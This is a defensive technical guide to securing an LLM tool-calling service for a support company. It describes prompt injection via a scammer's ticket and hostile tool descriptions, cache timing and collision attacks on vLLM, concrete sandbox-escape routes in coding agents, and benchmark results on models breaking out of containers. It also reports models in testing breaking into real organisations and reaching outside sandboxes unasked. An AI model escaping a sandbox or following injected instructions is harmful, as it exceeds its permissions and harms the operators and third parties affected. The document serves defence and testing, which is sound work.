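CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses a planning model and a quarantined model, but its planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before it sees any data. For the employee's request, the program would have three steps: look up T-48213, have the quarantined model summarise it, and email the result to the team leader. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

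The scammer's text can't add a fourth step, because the program is written before the lookup returns the ticket. It can still change the values the program handles. If the employee had asked the model to email "the address given in the ticket", the program would take the recipient from untrusted text, and only the policy check could stop the message.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't change which steps the program contains, assuming the user's request is honest and the policies are correct. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's result in advance to write code that processes it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needs full descriptions of tool results to perform reasonably, which AgentDojo's default tool definitions lack. The operator can write these descriptions once for each tool.

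*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) independently retested CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that its security depends heavily on its policy checks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but task success fell sharply.

The same paper found an unexpected bypass in the version without policy checks. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a loop that could carry out any instructions in the file. The program's steps were fixed, but one of them was to do what the file said. CaMeL's own evaluation included a similar case, in which a document directed a payment, but treated it as outside the threat model. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems fail on the same few cases and interprets this as a limit of tracking data. If an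 employee tells the model to follow whatever instructions are in T-48213, she gives the scammer her own authority, and data labels can't show that she didn't mean to.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives reason to be careful with AgentDojo results in general. With a recent model, none of the selected original attacks succeeded, even without a defence. The authors therefore generated new ones:

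| Defence | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 17.5% | Not compared here |
| **CaMeL** | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| **PromptArmor** | 7.5% | 90% |
| **DeBERTa** | 7.5% | 40% |

PromptArmor and DeBERTa try to detect injected text. Detection gives no guarantee, since an attacker can keep rewording the message until it gets through. CaMeL was the safest, but it completed fewer than a third as many tasks as PromptArmor. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% is only two attacks.

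Some designs use far more tokens than others. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured token use for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, while one based on FIDES added 29.6 times, because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step. Ordinary tool calls may produce different figures, but an operator considering FIDES should measure token use early.

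### Rules about the history of a call: FORGE

CaMeL and FIDES replace the agent's planner. FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, leaves the agent alone and puts a monitor between it and the outside world. The monitor keeps a graph of events, in which each message, tool call and result has links to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Operators write rules about this graph in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. One rule from the paper reads:

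`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule blocks action *a* if it sends something outside and both untrusted input and sensitive data influenced it. Two more rules pass these properties along the graph, so an event counts as tainted if it depends on any tainted event.

The result of looking up T-48213 is untrusted and sensitive, and both of the model's emails depend on it. FORGE blocks the email to the scammer because the address is outside the company, and allows the one to the team leader. It would also block an ordinary reply to the customer, because that reply would go outside the company and depend on the same ticket.

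A second kind of policy in the paper solves this by looking at individual arguments. It checks whether the user requested the action and whether the recipient came from an acceptable source. FORGE could then allow a reply that the employee requested to the customer's address, which comes from his account record, but would refuse the scammer's address, which comes from the text of the ticket.

Palumbo and colleagues compared this provenance policy with FIDES's policies on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. In the results below, they also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

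| Added defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.93 s |
| **Tool filter** | 3.1% | 73.4% | Not stated |
| **FIDES's policies in FORGE** | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.18 s |
| **Provenance policy in FORGE** | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.70 s |

The provenance policy was almost as secure as FIDES's policies and completed nearly twice as many tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because FORGE doesn't change the agent's planner and so appears to apply FIDES's policies without FIDES's method of hiding data. The tool filter also looks good. It let through about three times as many attacks as the provenance policy, but it completed more tasks and needs no labels or graph.

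FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph records events correctly. Code that opens its own network connection bypasses the monitor, which is one more reason to keep the interpreter offline.

The policy must also match what the operator meant. FORGE can use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues tell operators to check that the rules cover every requirement and add nothing else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats reliable translation as unsolved. Enforcing a formal policy is well understood by comparison.

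### Hostile and changed tool descriptions

Tool descriptions can also carry an attack, because they enter the prompt as text from the tool server. Suppose the company connects an outside currency converter. Its description could include an instruction to put the customer's name and address in a "note" field on every call, supposedly for compliance. This attack doesn't require a scammer to write a ticket, and the text would appear in every conversation that offers the tool.

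Most of the schemes above do not consider hostile tools. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) observes that most general defences for agents assume tools are trustworthy, and Costa and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. In Progent, the model that writes the first policy also reads the tool definitions, so a hostile description could affect the policy. Most of Progent's remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that even people would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Hand-written rules reduced attack success to zero.

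An operator can review and pin tool descriptions. Someone reads each tool's name, description and schema in full, including the argument descriptions, and saves an approved copy. Whenever the broker connects to the server, it compares what the server offers with this copy and disables any tool that differs. The chat application should also build its prompts from the approved copy, so that new text from the server never reaches the model.

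The comparison must be repeated, because a server can provide a harmless description during the review and change it later. vLLM could load a changed description at the next restart.

Pinning slows legitimate updates because every change needs a review. It also locks only the text, so the currency converter could keep its approved description and start recording everything it receives. The company should therefore give it a schema with only an amount, two currencies and a date, which leaves no field for a customer's address.

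### Separate contexts for separate tools

*IsolateGPT* (2024) proposes running each third-party application in isolation instead of having all tools share one prompt. A central hub passes information between applications, and the user must confirm potentially dangerous steps, such as communication between two applications or an irreversible action.

If the company used this design, the model that reads ticket T-48213 would have access to the ticket lookup but not to send_email. To follow the scammer's text, it would have to send the customer's details through the hub to the email application, and the employee would see a confirmation request. A hostile description of the currency converter would stay mostly within the converter's own context, although the hub needs some description of the converter to determine when to use it.

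The employee's legitimate request also requires moving data from tickets to email, so she would see confirmations for ordinary work too and could again start approving them out of habit. The broker could reduce this problem by automatically approving a fixed type of transfer, such as a summary sent to a team leader. IsolateGPT is most useful when an operator connects tools from several outside companies that don't need to share data.

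### Rules for the support service

The company has three tools and a few predictable tasks, so it can write its own rules and doesn't need a model to generate them. The chat application, as the broker, can fill in the customer and the team leader from company records, so the model writes only the message.

For other recipients, the broker can apply a simple version of the provenance policy. It allows an outside address only if the employee typed it herself or it appears in the customer's account record. It then asks her to confirm the message if the conversation contains any ticket text. The scammer's address fails the first test, so the employee never has to judge it. This rule needs no graph, because the chat application already stores the employee's messages separately from the tool results. However, if she pastes part of a ticket into the chat, the broker would treat any address in it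 as one she typed. The chat application could warn her when an address she has entered also appears in a ticket.

Progent becomes more attractive if staff start using the model for varied tasks that nobody planned for. The company should then deny all expansions at first and see which legitimate tasks fail before allowing any.

These rules do little to restrict the interpreter, because its only argument is a whole program. The broker can decide whether a task needs the interpreter and which spreadsheet to give it, but the sandbox has to control everything else.

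## Handling files, results and shared state that leave the sandbox

When a tool finishes, other programs use what it produced. If the support company's interpreter returns a spreadsheet of refunds, the chat application may preview it, a backup program may copy it, and an employee will probably open it. An attacker who controls the spreadsheet can try to exploit any of these programs, and the sandbox doesn't protect them because they run outside it.

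### Sandbox escapes in four coding agents

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways researchers at Pillar Security got around the sandboxes of the coding agents Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

These sandboxes generally let the agent write inside the project folder and protect everything outside it. But other programs on the developer's computer read that folder too, and some of them run what they find there. In four of the seven cases, the agent wrote a file that one of these programs later acted on:

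- A Cursor extension that looks for copies of Python ran one that the agent had altered.
- Cursor's extension for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, ran a helper named in the project's settings.
- Cursor ran commands from a file of "hooks", which are commands that start automatically at certain events.
- Antigravity ran a task file that the agent had written.

The other three cases had different causes. Codex approved a Git command because its name looked harmless, without checking the arguments. Antigravity's sandbox used a denylist with gaps. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach Docker's control socket, so they could use Docker to do work outside the sandbox.

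Cursor's developers fixed the three flaws that affected only Cursor, and Pillar lists the Docker flaw as fixed too. OpenAI fixed the Git command flaw and paid the researchers a bounty. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a malicious project. Google did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the news site Neowin.

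Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of activity, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as widespread, but the fixes and the bounty support the individual findings. Google's condition is a weak safeguard because developers open other people's projects all the time. A server that automatically collects and processes a tool's files may lack even that safeguard.

NVIDIA recommends blocking agents from changing any application's configuration files, even inside the project folder, and not letting users approve exceptions. It also recommends sandboxing the whole development environment, including hooks and any other programs the environment starts.

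### Where the pattern appears on a server

The support company can look for the same weakness by listing every program that reads a tool's output.

| Output | What reads it | What could go wrong | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spreadsheet** | The employee's spreadsheet program | A formula or macro runs when the file opens | Rebuild the file from plain values |
| **Chart** | The program that makes previews | A malformed image exploits a flaw in the image library | Convert it in a separate process with few rights |
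| **Text result** | The model | The model follows an instruction in the text | Label it as untrusted and limit later tool calls |
| **Final answer** | The employee's browser | The browser runs a script or loads an outside image | Remove scripts and block outside images |
| **Folder of code** | Git, or a program that builds and tests software | Settings in the folder start a command | Accept individual files, and run any tests in a sandbox |

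The model's final answer can leak data, which is easy to overlook because the answer seems to be only text. If the chat application displays images from any website, an injected instruction can make the model put a customer's details into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The employee's browser then sends those details to the attacker when it requests the image. The interpreter's network rules don't block this request because it comes from the employee's computer.

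### Returning a file from the interpreter

Suppose an employee asks for last month's refunds as a spreadsheet and a chart. The company can use a small trusted program, the collector, to copy the results out of the sandbox.

The collector should accept only fixed formats, in this case one CSV table and one PNG chart, and should check each file's contents as well as its name. It should also refuse links to other files, because a link to a password file could make the collector copy the password file instead. The collector then gives each file a new random name and saves it in a folder that no other program searches for settings or code. These rules keep out executable configuration because a file the model named as a hook or a task would be either rejected or saved as ordinary data.

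Size limits must cover the data after expansion as well as the file itself. In vLLM, a request of a few hundred bytes can describe an embedding, a list of numbers that represents text or media, that would fill hundreds of gibibytes of memory, so vLLM checks the declared size before it allocates any memory. It also limits downloaded media to 256 MB and images to about 179 million pixels by default. The company's collector can be much stricter, with limits of perhaps 5 MB per file, 50,000 rows per table and four million pixels per chart.

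A separate process should then open the files. It needs no network connection or credentials, and should have access to only one job's files. It reads the CSV file, writes the values into a new spreadsheet, and stores anything that looks like a formula as plain text. It also decodes the chart and saves it as a new image. If the chart exploits a flaw in the image library, the attacker takes over a process that holds one employee's results, not the chat application with its stored conversations. Staff lose any formulas the model wrote, which may be inconvenient, so the company could allow a short list of simple ones, such as sums.

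### Labelling results before they re-enter the prompt

The interpreter also returns text, such as the refund total or an error message, which becomes part of the model's next prompt. The broker should label this text as untrusted and record which tool produced it and which data the tool had read. It should store all of this information separately from the text, because an attacker can write "verified by the operator" inside a result.

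The prompt should also mark where the result begins and ends, and always keep it separate from the operator's instructions. The model can still follow an instruction inside the result, so the label is more useful to the broker, which uses it to enforce rules such as the email confirmation described in the previous section. FIDES applies such labels more thoroughly.

File names and error messages need the label too, since customers can influence both. The chat application should also store the label with saved files. Otherwise, if an employee reopens the spreadsheet next week, the application may treat it as her own upload. Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend tracking which files a user created and which an agent created.

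### What requests share inside vLLM

Results can also pass between users without any file. vLLM, which does not isolate tenants within one server process, schedules requests from different callers together and keeps their data in the same caches.

The prefix cache is the best-studied example. A model must process the whole prompt before it can answer, and the engine stores the intermediate results for each token. If another prompt begins with the same text, the engine reuses those results and starts answering sooner. This saves a lot of computation in tool calling, because every request may start with the same instructions and tool definitions.

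Reusing cached prompt prefixes saves time, but it can also reveal what other users have asked. Suppose the personnel department shares the company's vLLM server and begins each prompt with a standard form followed by an employee's name. Someone who knows the form could send it repeatedly with different names. An unusually fast reply would suggest that personnel had recently asked about that person. An attacker may be able to reconstruct more of the prompt by extending a correct guess a little at a time.

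The chat application makes this harder for support staff because it puts its own instructions at the start of every prompt. Anyone who can send requests directly to vLLM can choose the whole prompt, which is another reason to block direct access from office laptops and the interpreter.

### How serious the timing leak is

This leak in vLLM has the identifier CVE-2025-46570. OSV (2025) includes the original report's measurements, given as AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen request without a cached prefix takes longer than a randomly chosen request with one. A value of 0.5 means that timing reveals nothing, and 1 means that it separates the two perfectly. The AUC was 0.571 for a prefix of one token and 0.99 for eight tokens. The report says an attacker can "reasonably distinguish" the two cases even at one token, which overstates a result so close to chance. At eight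 tokens, one measurement would nearly always be enough.

Other tests suggest that conditions matter a great deal. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured the delay for several models on two kinds of GPU. The difference was easier to see with long prefixes, large models and a lightly loaded server. It was negligible with a very small model, and waiting time on a busy server hid it almost completely. They found prompts under 100 tokens hard to tell apart. Their version of vLLM cached text in blocks of 16 tokens, so the eight-token result may come from a different configuration.

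Some servers may leak less clearly than the original report suggests, but operators shouldn't rely on heavy traffic to hide the leak, because most servers have quiet periods.

OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the vLLM flaw at only 2.6 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.9.0 as affected. Upgrading alone does not close the leak because, according to Pennas and colleagues, vLLM responded by adding an optional setting, called a cache salt, that operators have to use.

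### Cache salts and what they cost

A cache salt is a value the engine mixes into the key for the first block of a cached prompt. Two requests can share cached text only if they carry the same salt. vLLM recommends a long random value and warns operators to keep it secret, because an attacker who learns another tenant's salt can use the timing attack against that tenant. A user name or account number would be too easy to guess.

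The support company's chat application should add the salt itself and discard any salt that arrives from a browser. If several applications send requests to vLLM, a gateway in front of the server can do this for all of them.

A salt prevents some useful sharing, and more salts prevent more of it. Suppose the company's instructions and tool definitions take 3,000 tokens and the cache uses 128 KiB per token, about what Llama 3 8B uses at 16-bit precision. One cached copy then takes about 375 MiB. With a separate salt for each of the 200 staff, the server would need about 73 GiB to keep everyone's copy, so it would probably have to discard some copies and recompute them. With one salt for support and another for personnel, it would need only two copies, or 750 MiB.

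Published measurements vary for the same reason:

| Source | Cost of isolating the cache |
|---|---|
| Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage* | About 45% longer median wait for the first token, on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load |
| Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy* | About 5% lower throughput with isolation by account, or 20% where accounts had more text in common |
| Pennas and colleagues | No noticeable cost where users shared no text, and a complete loss of reuse where users shared text only with each other |

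All three papers propose alternatives to isolation, so the researchers have some reason to test conditions in which isolation adds a lot of overhead. The company should measure that overhead with its own prompts.

The alternatives are meant to keep the shared cache without the leak. CacheSolidarity lets users share a prefix until a second user reuses it, then limits further reuse beyond that point. It leaves about 4% of prompts unprotected, and Pennas and colleagues say full isolation is the only reliable choice when an operator needs absolute security. Mirage monitors for users who try many continuations of the same sensitive prefix, and delays the answers so that a cached prefix looks uncached. An attacker can still make some guesses before the delay begins.

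Sun and Xiao argue that even isolation by account is too weak for AI agents, because an injected instruction could make an agent test guesses about other requests in the same account. In their experiment, an attacker inside the victim's account picked the right prompt from eight candidates in 28% of trials, compared with 12.5% by chance. Their system, Isonomy, delays the first token until about when it would have appeared without the hidden cache entry, and kept about 98% of normal throughput. It is a research system and assumes that clients can't detect each other's load on the server.

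For the support company, one salt per department is enough. The staff in a department may already see the same tickets, and the interpreter can't send requests to vLLM.

### Media identifiers that collide

vLLM also caches images, audio and video. A client can attach its own identifier to a media file, and vLLM then uses that identifier to look up the file without examining its contents. This saves time when the client sends a large file repeatedly.

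Two clients may use the same identifier for different files, in which case vLLM keeps the first file's cached data and uses it for both. If support and personnel each label an image "scan1", a question about a customer's damaged parcel could produce an answer about an employee's medical certificate. An attacker who can guess identifiers can cause this deliberately.

A salt gives only partial protection, because it separates entries in the prefix cache but not in the caches of processed media. The gateway should replace each file identifier supplied by a client with a random one that belongs to a single tenant, or remove it. If the identifier is removed, vLLM calculates one from the file's contents, which makes each request take longer.

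Calculated identifiers can also collide if the calculation leaves something out. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Cache Me, Catch You* that vLLM calculated an image's identifier from its pixel data but ignored its dimensions and colour palette, so two images that looked different could have the same identifier. They used such collisions to deceive an image-review program. They also found weaknesses in how several engines identified cached text. After a search of about 30 minutes on two processor cores, they could make a malicious prompt's cached data affect answers to other prompts.

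Wu and colleagues recommend that the identifier cover everything that affects meaning, that each tenant have a separate set of identifiers, and that engines use a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it extremely hard to find two inputs with the same hash value. vLLM has adopted their fixes. Operators should still check the `--prefix-caching-hash-algo` setting, which offers SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, and xxHash, which is faster but lacks this protection.

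### Keeping cache directories private

vLLM also writes caches to disk, mostly under `~/.cache/vllm`, and some of these files can contain code that the server will run, as mentioned earlier. A shared cache directory therefore creates the same problem as the project folders in Pillar's research, because one program can write a file that a more privileged program will run.

An operator might share a vLLM cache directory between servers because compiling a model's code takes time, and a new server starts faster if it reuses files that another server has already prepared. But if the support and personnel departments have separate vLLM servers that share one cache directory, an attacker who takes over one server can plant code for the other to run.

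Each server should have its own directory that only its user account can read and write. To speed up new servers, the company can prepare the files once in a trusted build job and give each server its own copy. vLLM gives the same advice for directories that operators mount into containers. When compile caching is off, the Triton compiler uses a separate directory, `~/.triton/cache`, which needs the same protection.

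### Reusing sandboxes

A reused sandbox is another form of shared state. Suppose an injected instruction in a ticket leads the model to write code that leaves a program running in the interpreter's sandbox. If the company later uses the same sandbox for another customer's spreadsheet, that program may be able to read or change it. Deleting the files from the first task would not stop the program, because it is already in memory.

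| Sandbox lifetime | What a later job can inherit | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| **One call** | Nothing, unless the operator copies it in | Very sensitive data, or jobs that don't build on each other |
| **One conversation** | Files and programs from earlier calls in that conversation | Most spreadsheet work |
| **One employee** | Data and changes from every customer the employee has helped | Long projects that involve only the employee's own data |
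| **Everyone** | Data and changes from all users | Reviewed tools that don't run model-written code |

NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime so that code, confidential material and secrets don't build up in it. A new sandbox for every call gives the cleanest separation, but it adds a start-up delay and makes the model reload the spreadsheet each time. The support company already starts a new conversation for each customer, so it can use one sandbox per conversation and destroy it when the conversation ends.

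If an employee returns to a job later, the collector can copy the saved spreadsheet into a new sandbox. It should not restore the old sandbox's whole home folder, because a settings file there could restart the attacker's program.

### When each tenant needs its own server

Salts and random media identifiers prevent particular leaks, but the vLLM project says that such options "are not an isolation boundary". Tenants on one server still share its memory and parser, so a flaw such as the one in the Qwen3-Coder parser could expose every tenant's prompts at once. One tenant can also slow the server for everyone, because by default a single request can generate up to 16,384 separate answers. The project suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services.

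The main drawback of separate servers is that each one loads its own copy of the model into GPU memory. In the tests by Pennas and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model took up 24.3 GB of a 40 GB GPU. Two copies would not fit, so a second tenant would need a second GPU even if it sent only a few requests a day.

Tenants can reasonably share a server if they belong to the same organisation, could see each other's data without serious harm, and can reach vLLM only through an application that controls the salts and identifiers. Two support teams would usually qualify. Separate servers are worth the expense when tenants are different companies, when a contract or law requires their data to be kept separate, or when tenants can write their own requests or choose their own tools.

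Personnel should therefore have its own server, because some of its cases concern the same staff who use the support service. If the department can't justify its own GPU, it could run a smaller model or use a hosted service. Its server also needs its own cache directory, credentials, tool servers and sandboxes, since a shared tool server could let one department's data reach the other.

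## Testing the boundaries and responding when one fails

The support company now has rules for its parser, sandbox, network, credentials and tool calls, but a setup mistake could make any of them ineffective. According to InfoQ (2026), a routing mistake left the environment for some of Anthropic's 2026 security tests connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Three models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them in July, when it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

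Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would probably have revealed the mistake. Operators should run simple probes like this before a service goes live.

### An acceptance test for the support service

An acceptance test checks whether a finished deployment behaves as its designers intended. Each probe below attempts a harmless action that a boundary should block. The company runs the probes on its real configuration but uses invented tickets, customers and keys, so a failed test exposes no real data.

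| Boundary | Harmless probe | Expected refusal | Log entry that should appear | What a missing entry means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parser** | Submit a tool definition with an untyped argument, and a call that gives it the value "2 + 2" | The service rejects the definition. If the call gets through, the value must still be the text "2 + 2", not 4 | Validator: untyped argument refused | Requests can bypass the validator |
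| **Process rights** | In the interpreter, print the user name and start 101 idle processes | The user is not root, and the last process fails to start | Host: process limit reached | The limit doesn't apply to this sandbox, or nobody collects the host's logs |
| **Mounts** | Put a marker file on the host, outside the job's folder, and try to open it from the interpreter | The file does not exist inside the sandbox | Test program: probe ran, file not found. The host's alarm on the file stays silent | The probe never ran, so the result is unknown |
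| **Network** | Connect from the interpreter to a test server on the internet and another on the office network | Both connections fail | Firewall: two refusals, with sandbox and destination | The traffic took another route, or logging is off. The test servers' own logs show which |
| **Name lookups** | Look up a random name under a domain the company owns | The lookup fails | DNS filter: one refusal | The lookup may have left the network. The domain's own DNS server would have a record of it |
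| **Credentials** | Send the ticket lookup an expired token, then a valid token for another service | The lookup refuses both | Ticket lookup: "expired" and "wrong audience" | The lookup doesn't check tokens, or doesn't record refusals |
| **Permissions per call** | With one test customer's ticket open, request another's, then email an unknown test address | The broker refuses both calls | Broker: employee, tool, arguments and the rule that applied | The call reached the tool without passing the broker |
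| **Tenants** | Send a request to the personnel department's server with the support service's key | The server refuses the key | Personnel's proxy: one refusal | The request went around the proxy |

A refusal alone doesn't prove that a boundary works, because a crashed interpreter would also fail to connect, and the network row would look like a pass. The tester should therefore run a permitted job first, such as adding up a column of invented refunds. The tester should also open the marker file from the host once to confirm that its alarm goes off.

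The probes should also ignore any rule that a program can choose not to follow. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder describes a proposed scale that rates each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A proxy that programs find through an environment variable scores only 1, because a program can ignore the variable. Kernel rules score 3 if nobody can undo them once they apply. To tell these apart, the network probe should try to connect without using the proxy settings.

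Researchers have automated some of these checks. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks whether a framework for AI safety tests allows data leaks, unauthorised file changes or unwanted network access.

### Asking a model to look for gaps

Hand-written probes find only the gaps their author thought of. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking abilities to have the model look for gaps as well. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. The support company could do this on a copy of the interpreter's machine that holds no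 real data and has no connection to the office network.

Models may also cross a boundary without being asked. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful for the task outside. Recent models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). The rate fell to about 2% or less when the operator's instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

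Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not present these rates as estimates of how often this happens in real use. The models also often suspected they were being tested, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 67% of scenarios. Still, the company can add a few lines of rules with almost no effort. Anthropic recommends writing them as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In its own incidents the claim was false, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

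Giving the model a tool for reporting sandbox flaws also reduced escape attempts by 7 to 33 percentage points, according to Infobae.

### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can break out of a container sandbox when told to. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers added deliberately. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration (the software that manages containers across machines), eight are in the container runtime and its settings, and six are in the kernel and the features it uses to separate containers.

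Each container runs inside a virtual machine, and the model succeeds if it submits a secret piece of text stored in a file on the virtual machine. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't harm the researchers' own systems. The researchers tell the model to escape but don't tell it which weakness is present.

The original tests covered nine models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best:

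| Difficulty | Number of tasks | Kind of weakness | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 6 | Obvious misconfigurations and well-known techniques | Nearly every attempt, judging by their overall rates |
| **3** | 7 | Weaknesses that need specific knowledge or several steps | 40% |
| **4 and 5** | 5 | Complex flaws, including some in the kernel | None |

Across all 18 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49%. The paper also gives 56% for Opus 4.5, perhaps because errors interrupted 13 of its attempts. Smaller models did much worse, with 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B.

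Each doubling of the token budget raised success by roughly the same amount, and many attempts cost about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a model's failure at one budget does not rule out a vulnerability.

These results soon became outdated. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary by the government institute behind the benchmark, states that no model solved the hardest tasks. In the revised paper, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, all of which involved a crashed sandbox. A larger budget may explain part of the improvement, since the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the original nine models. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its strongest released models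 for cyber tasks, so the benchmark results probably understate what current models can do.

Every task in the benchmark contains a weakness, so it doesn't measure how often a model would escape from a fully patched and carefully configured container. It also doesn't test escapes from virtual machines. Its clearest lesson for the support company is that a capable model will find an exposed control socket, an unnecessary administrator right or an overdue patch. Models even found four routes that the researchers had not intended, two of which used default login details left in the virtual machine.

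Marchand and colleagues also cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it. If the company rents a virtual machine for the interpreter, it follows this advice for the boundary between the interpreter and the company's other systems. Only gVisor would still separate one employee's session from another's.

Attempts to exploit a flaw occasionally crash the sandbox, so the company should investigate any crash it can't explain.

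### What 300 failed attempts can prove

Suppose the company has a model try to escape from the interpreter's sandbox 300 times, and it never succeeds. The true chance of escape per attempt, p, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

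If the true rate were higher than that, 300 failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

A 1% escape rate per attempt is a concern, because an attacker who could make 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting out at least once.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find its three incidents, which involved six runs in total, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. At that rate of about one run in 23,500, 300 independent trials would have a 99% chance of finding no failures.

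Independence is a strong assumption, even without an attacker. If the company's 300 attempts were ten ideas that the model repeated 30 times each, they might provide little more evidence than ten attempts, for which the upper bound is 26%. Anthropic's six runs were not independent, since four affected the same organisation. A misconfiguration affects every run in that environment, and no number of runs in a correctly configured environment will reveal it.

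An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success, because each failure provides information for the next attempt. The attacker can learn which kernel the sandbox uses, drop the methods that failed and wait for a new vulnerability. Once the attacker finds a reliable method, the chance of success may stay close to 100%. The agents in OpenAI's test environment failed three times to get through the rebuilt package proxy, then succeeded two days later by exploiting a different flaw.

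The 1% bound therefore applies only to attackers like the one in the test, with the same model, token budget, instructions and sandbox. The company should report these conditions with the number. It should also spend more of its testing budget on varied attempts than on repeats.

### When a boundary fails

Suppose the alarm on the marker file goes off. No sandbox should be able to see that file, so code from the interpreter has probably reached the host. The company should already have decided who can switch off the tools, and that person should not need to prove an attack first.

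1. Stop tool execution. The broker refuses all new calls, and the firewall cuts off the interpreter's machine from everything except the investigators. Refusing new calls isn't enough, because code that is already running would continue. The machine stays switched on for now, since its memory may hold evidence.

2. Revoke tokens and replace keys. The ticket lookup refuses every token issued before the alarm, since a stolen one could otherwise work until it expires. The company also replaces any long-lived key that the interpreter's machine or its proxy could use, and does this from a different machine.

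3. Preserve the logs. Someone copies the records of the broker, firewall, DNS filter, proxy and database to storage that the affected machine can't change, turns off automatic deletion, and saves the machine's memory and disk. Investigators may need old records. Anthropic did not discover one incident from January 2026 until August, and it scanned about 481 million transcripts in its search, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the January records by then.

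4. Rebuild the host. The company installs the machine again from a trusted image, with new keys, and deletes every pre-started sandbox. Removing the attacker's files from the old system is not enough, because investigators could miss one. Home folders and caches from the old machine should not return.

5. Find out what the attacker could reach. The trust map and the network graph give the worst case, and the logs may narrow it. If the logs for a connection are missing, the company should assume that the attacker used it. It should also trace spreadsheets and charts that left the interpreter after the escape, since staff may have opened them. Each newly affected machine goes through the earlier steps as well.

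6. Patch and retest. The company fixes the cause and adds a probe for it to the acceptance test. The probe should fail on a copy of the old configuration and pass on the new one. Then the company runs the whole test again and restores one tool at a time, starting with the ticket lookup.

The company also has to tell the people affected, who may not know about the failure. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review of the transcripts began, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. Two of them had been unaware of the intrusion. Data protection laws can also set deadlines. EU law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator.

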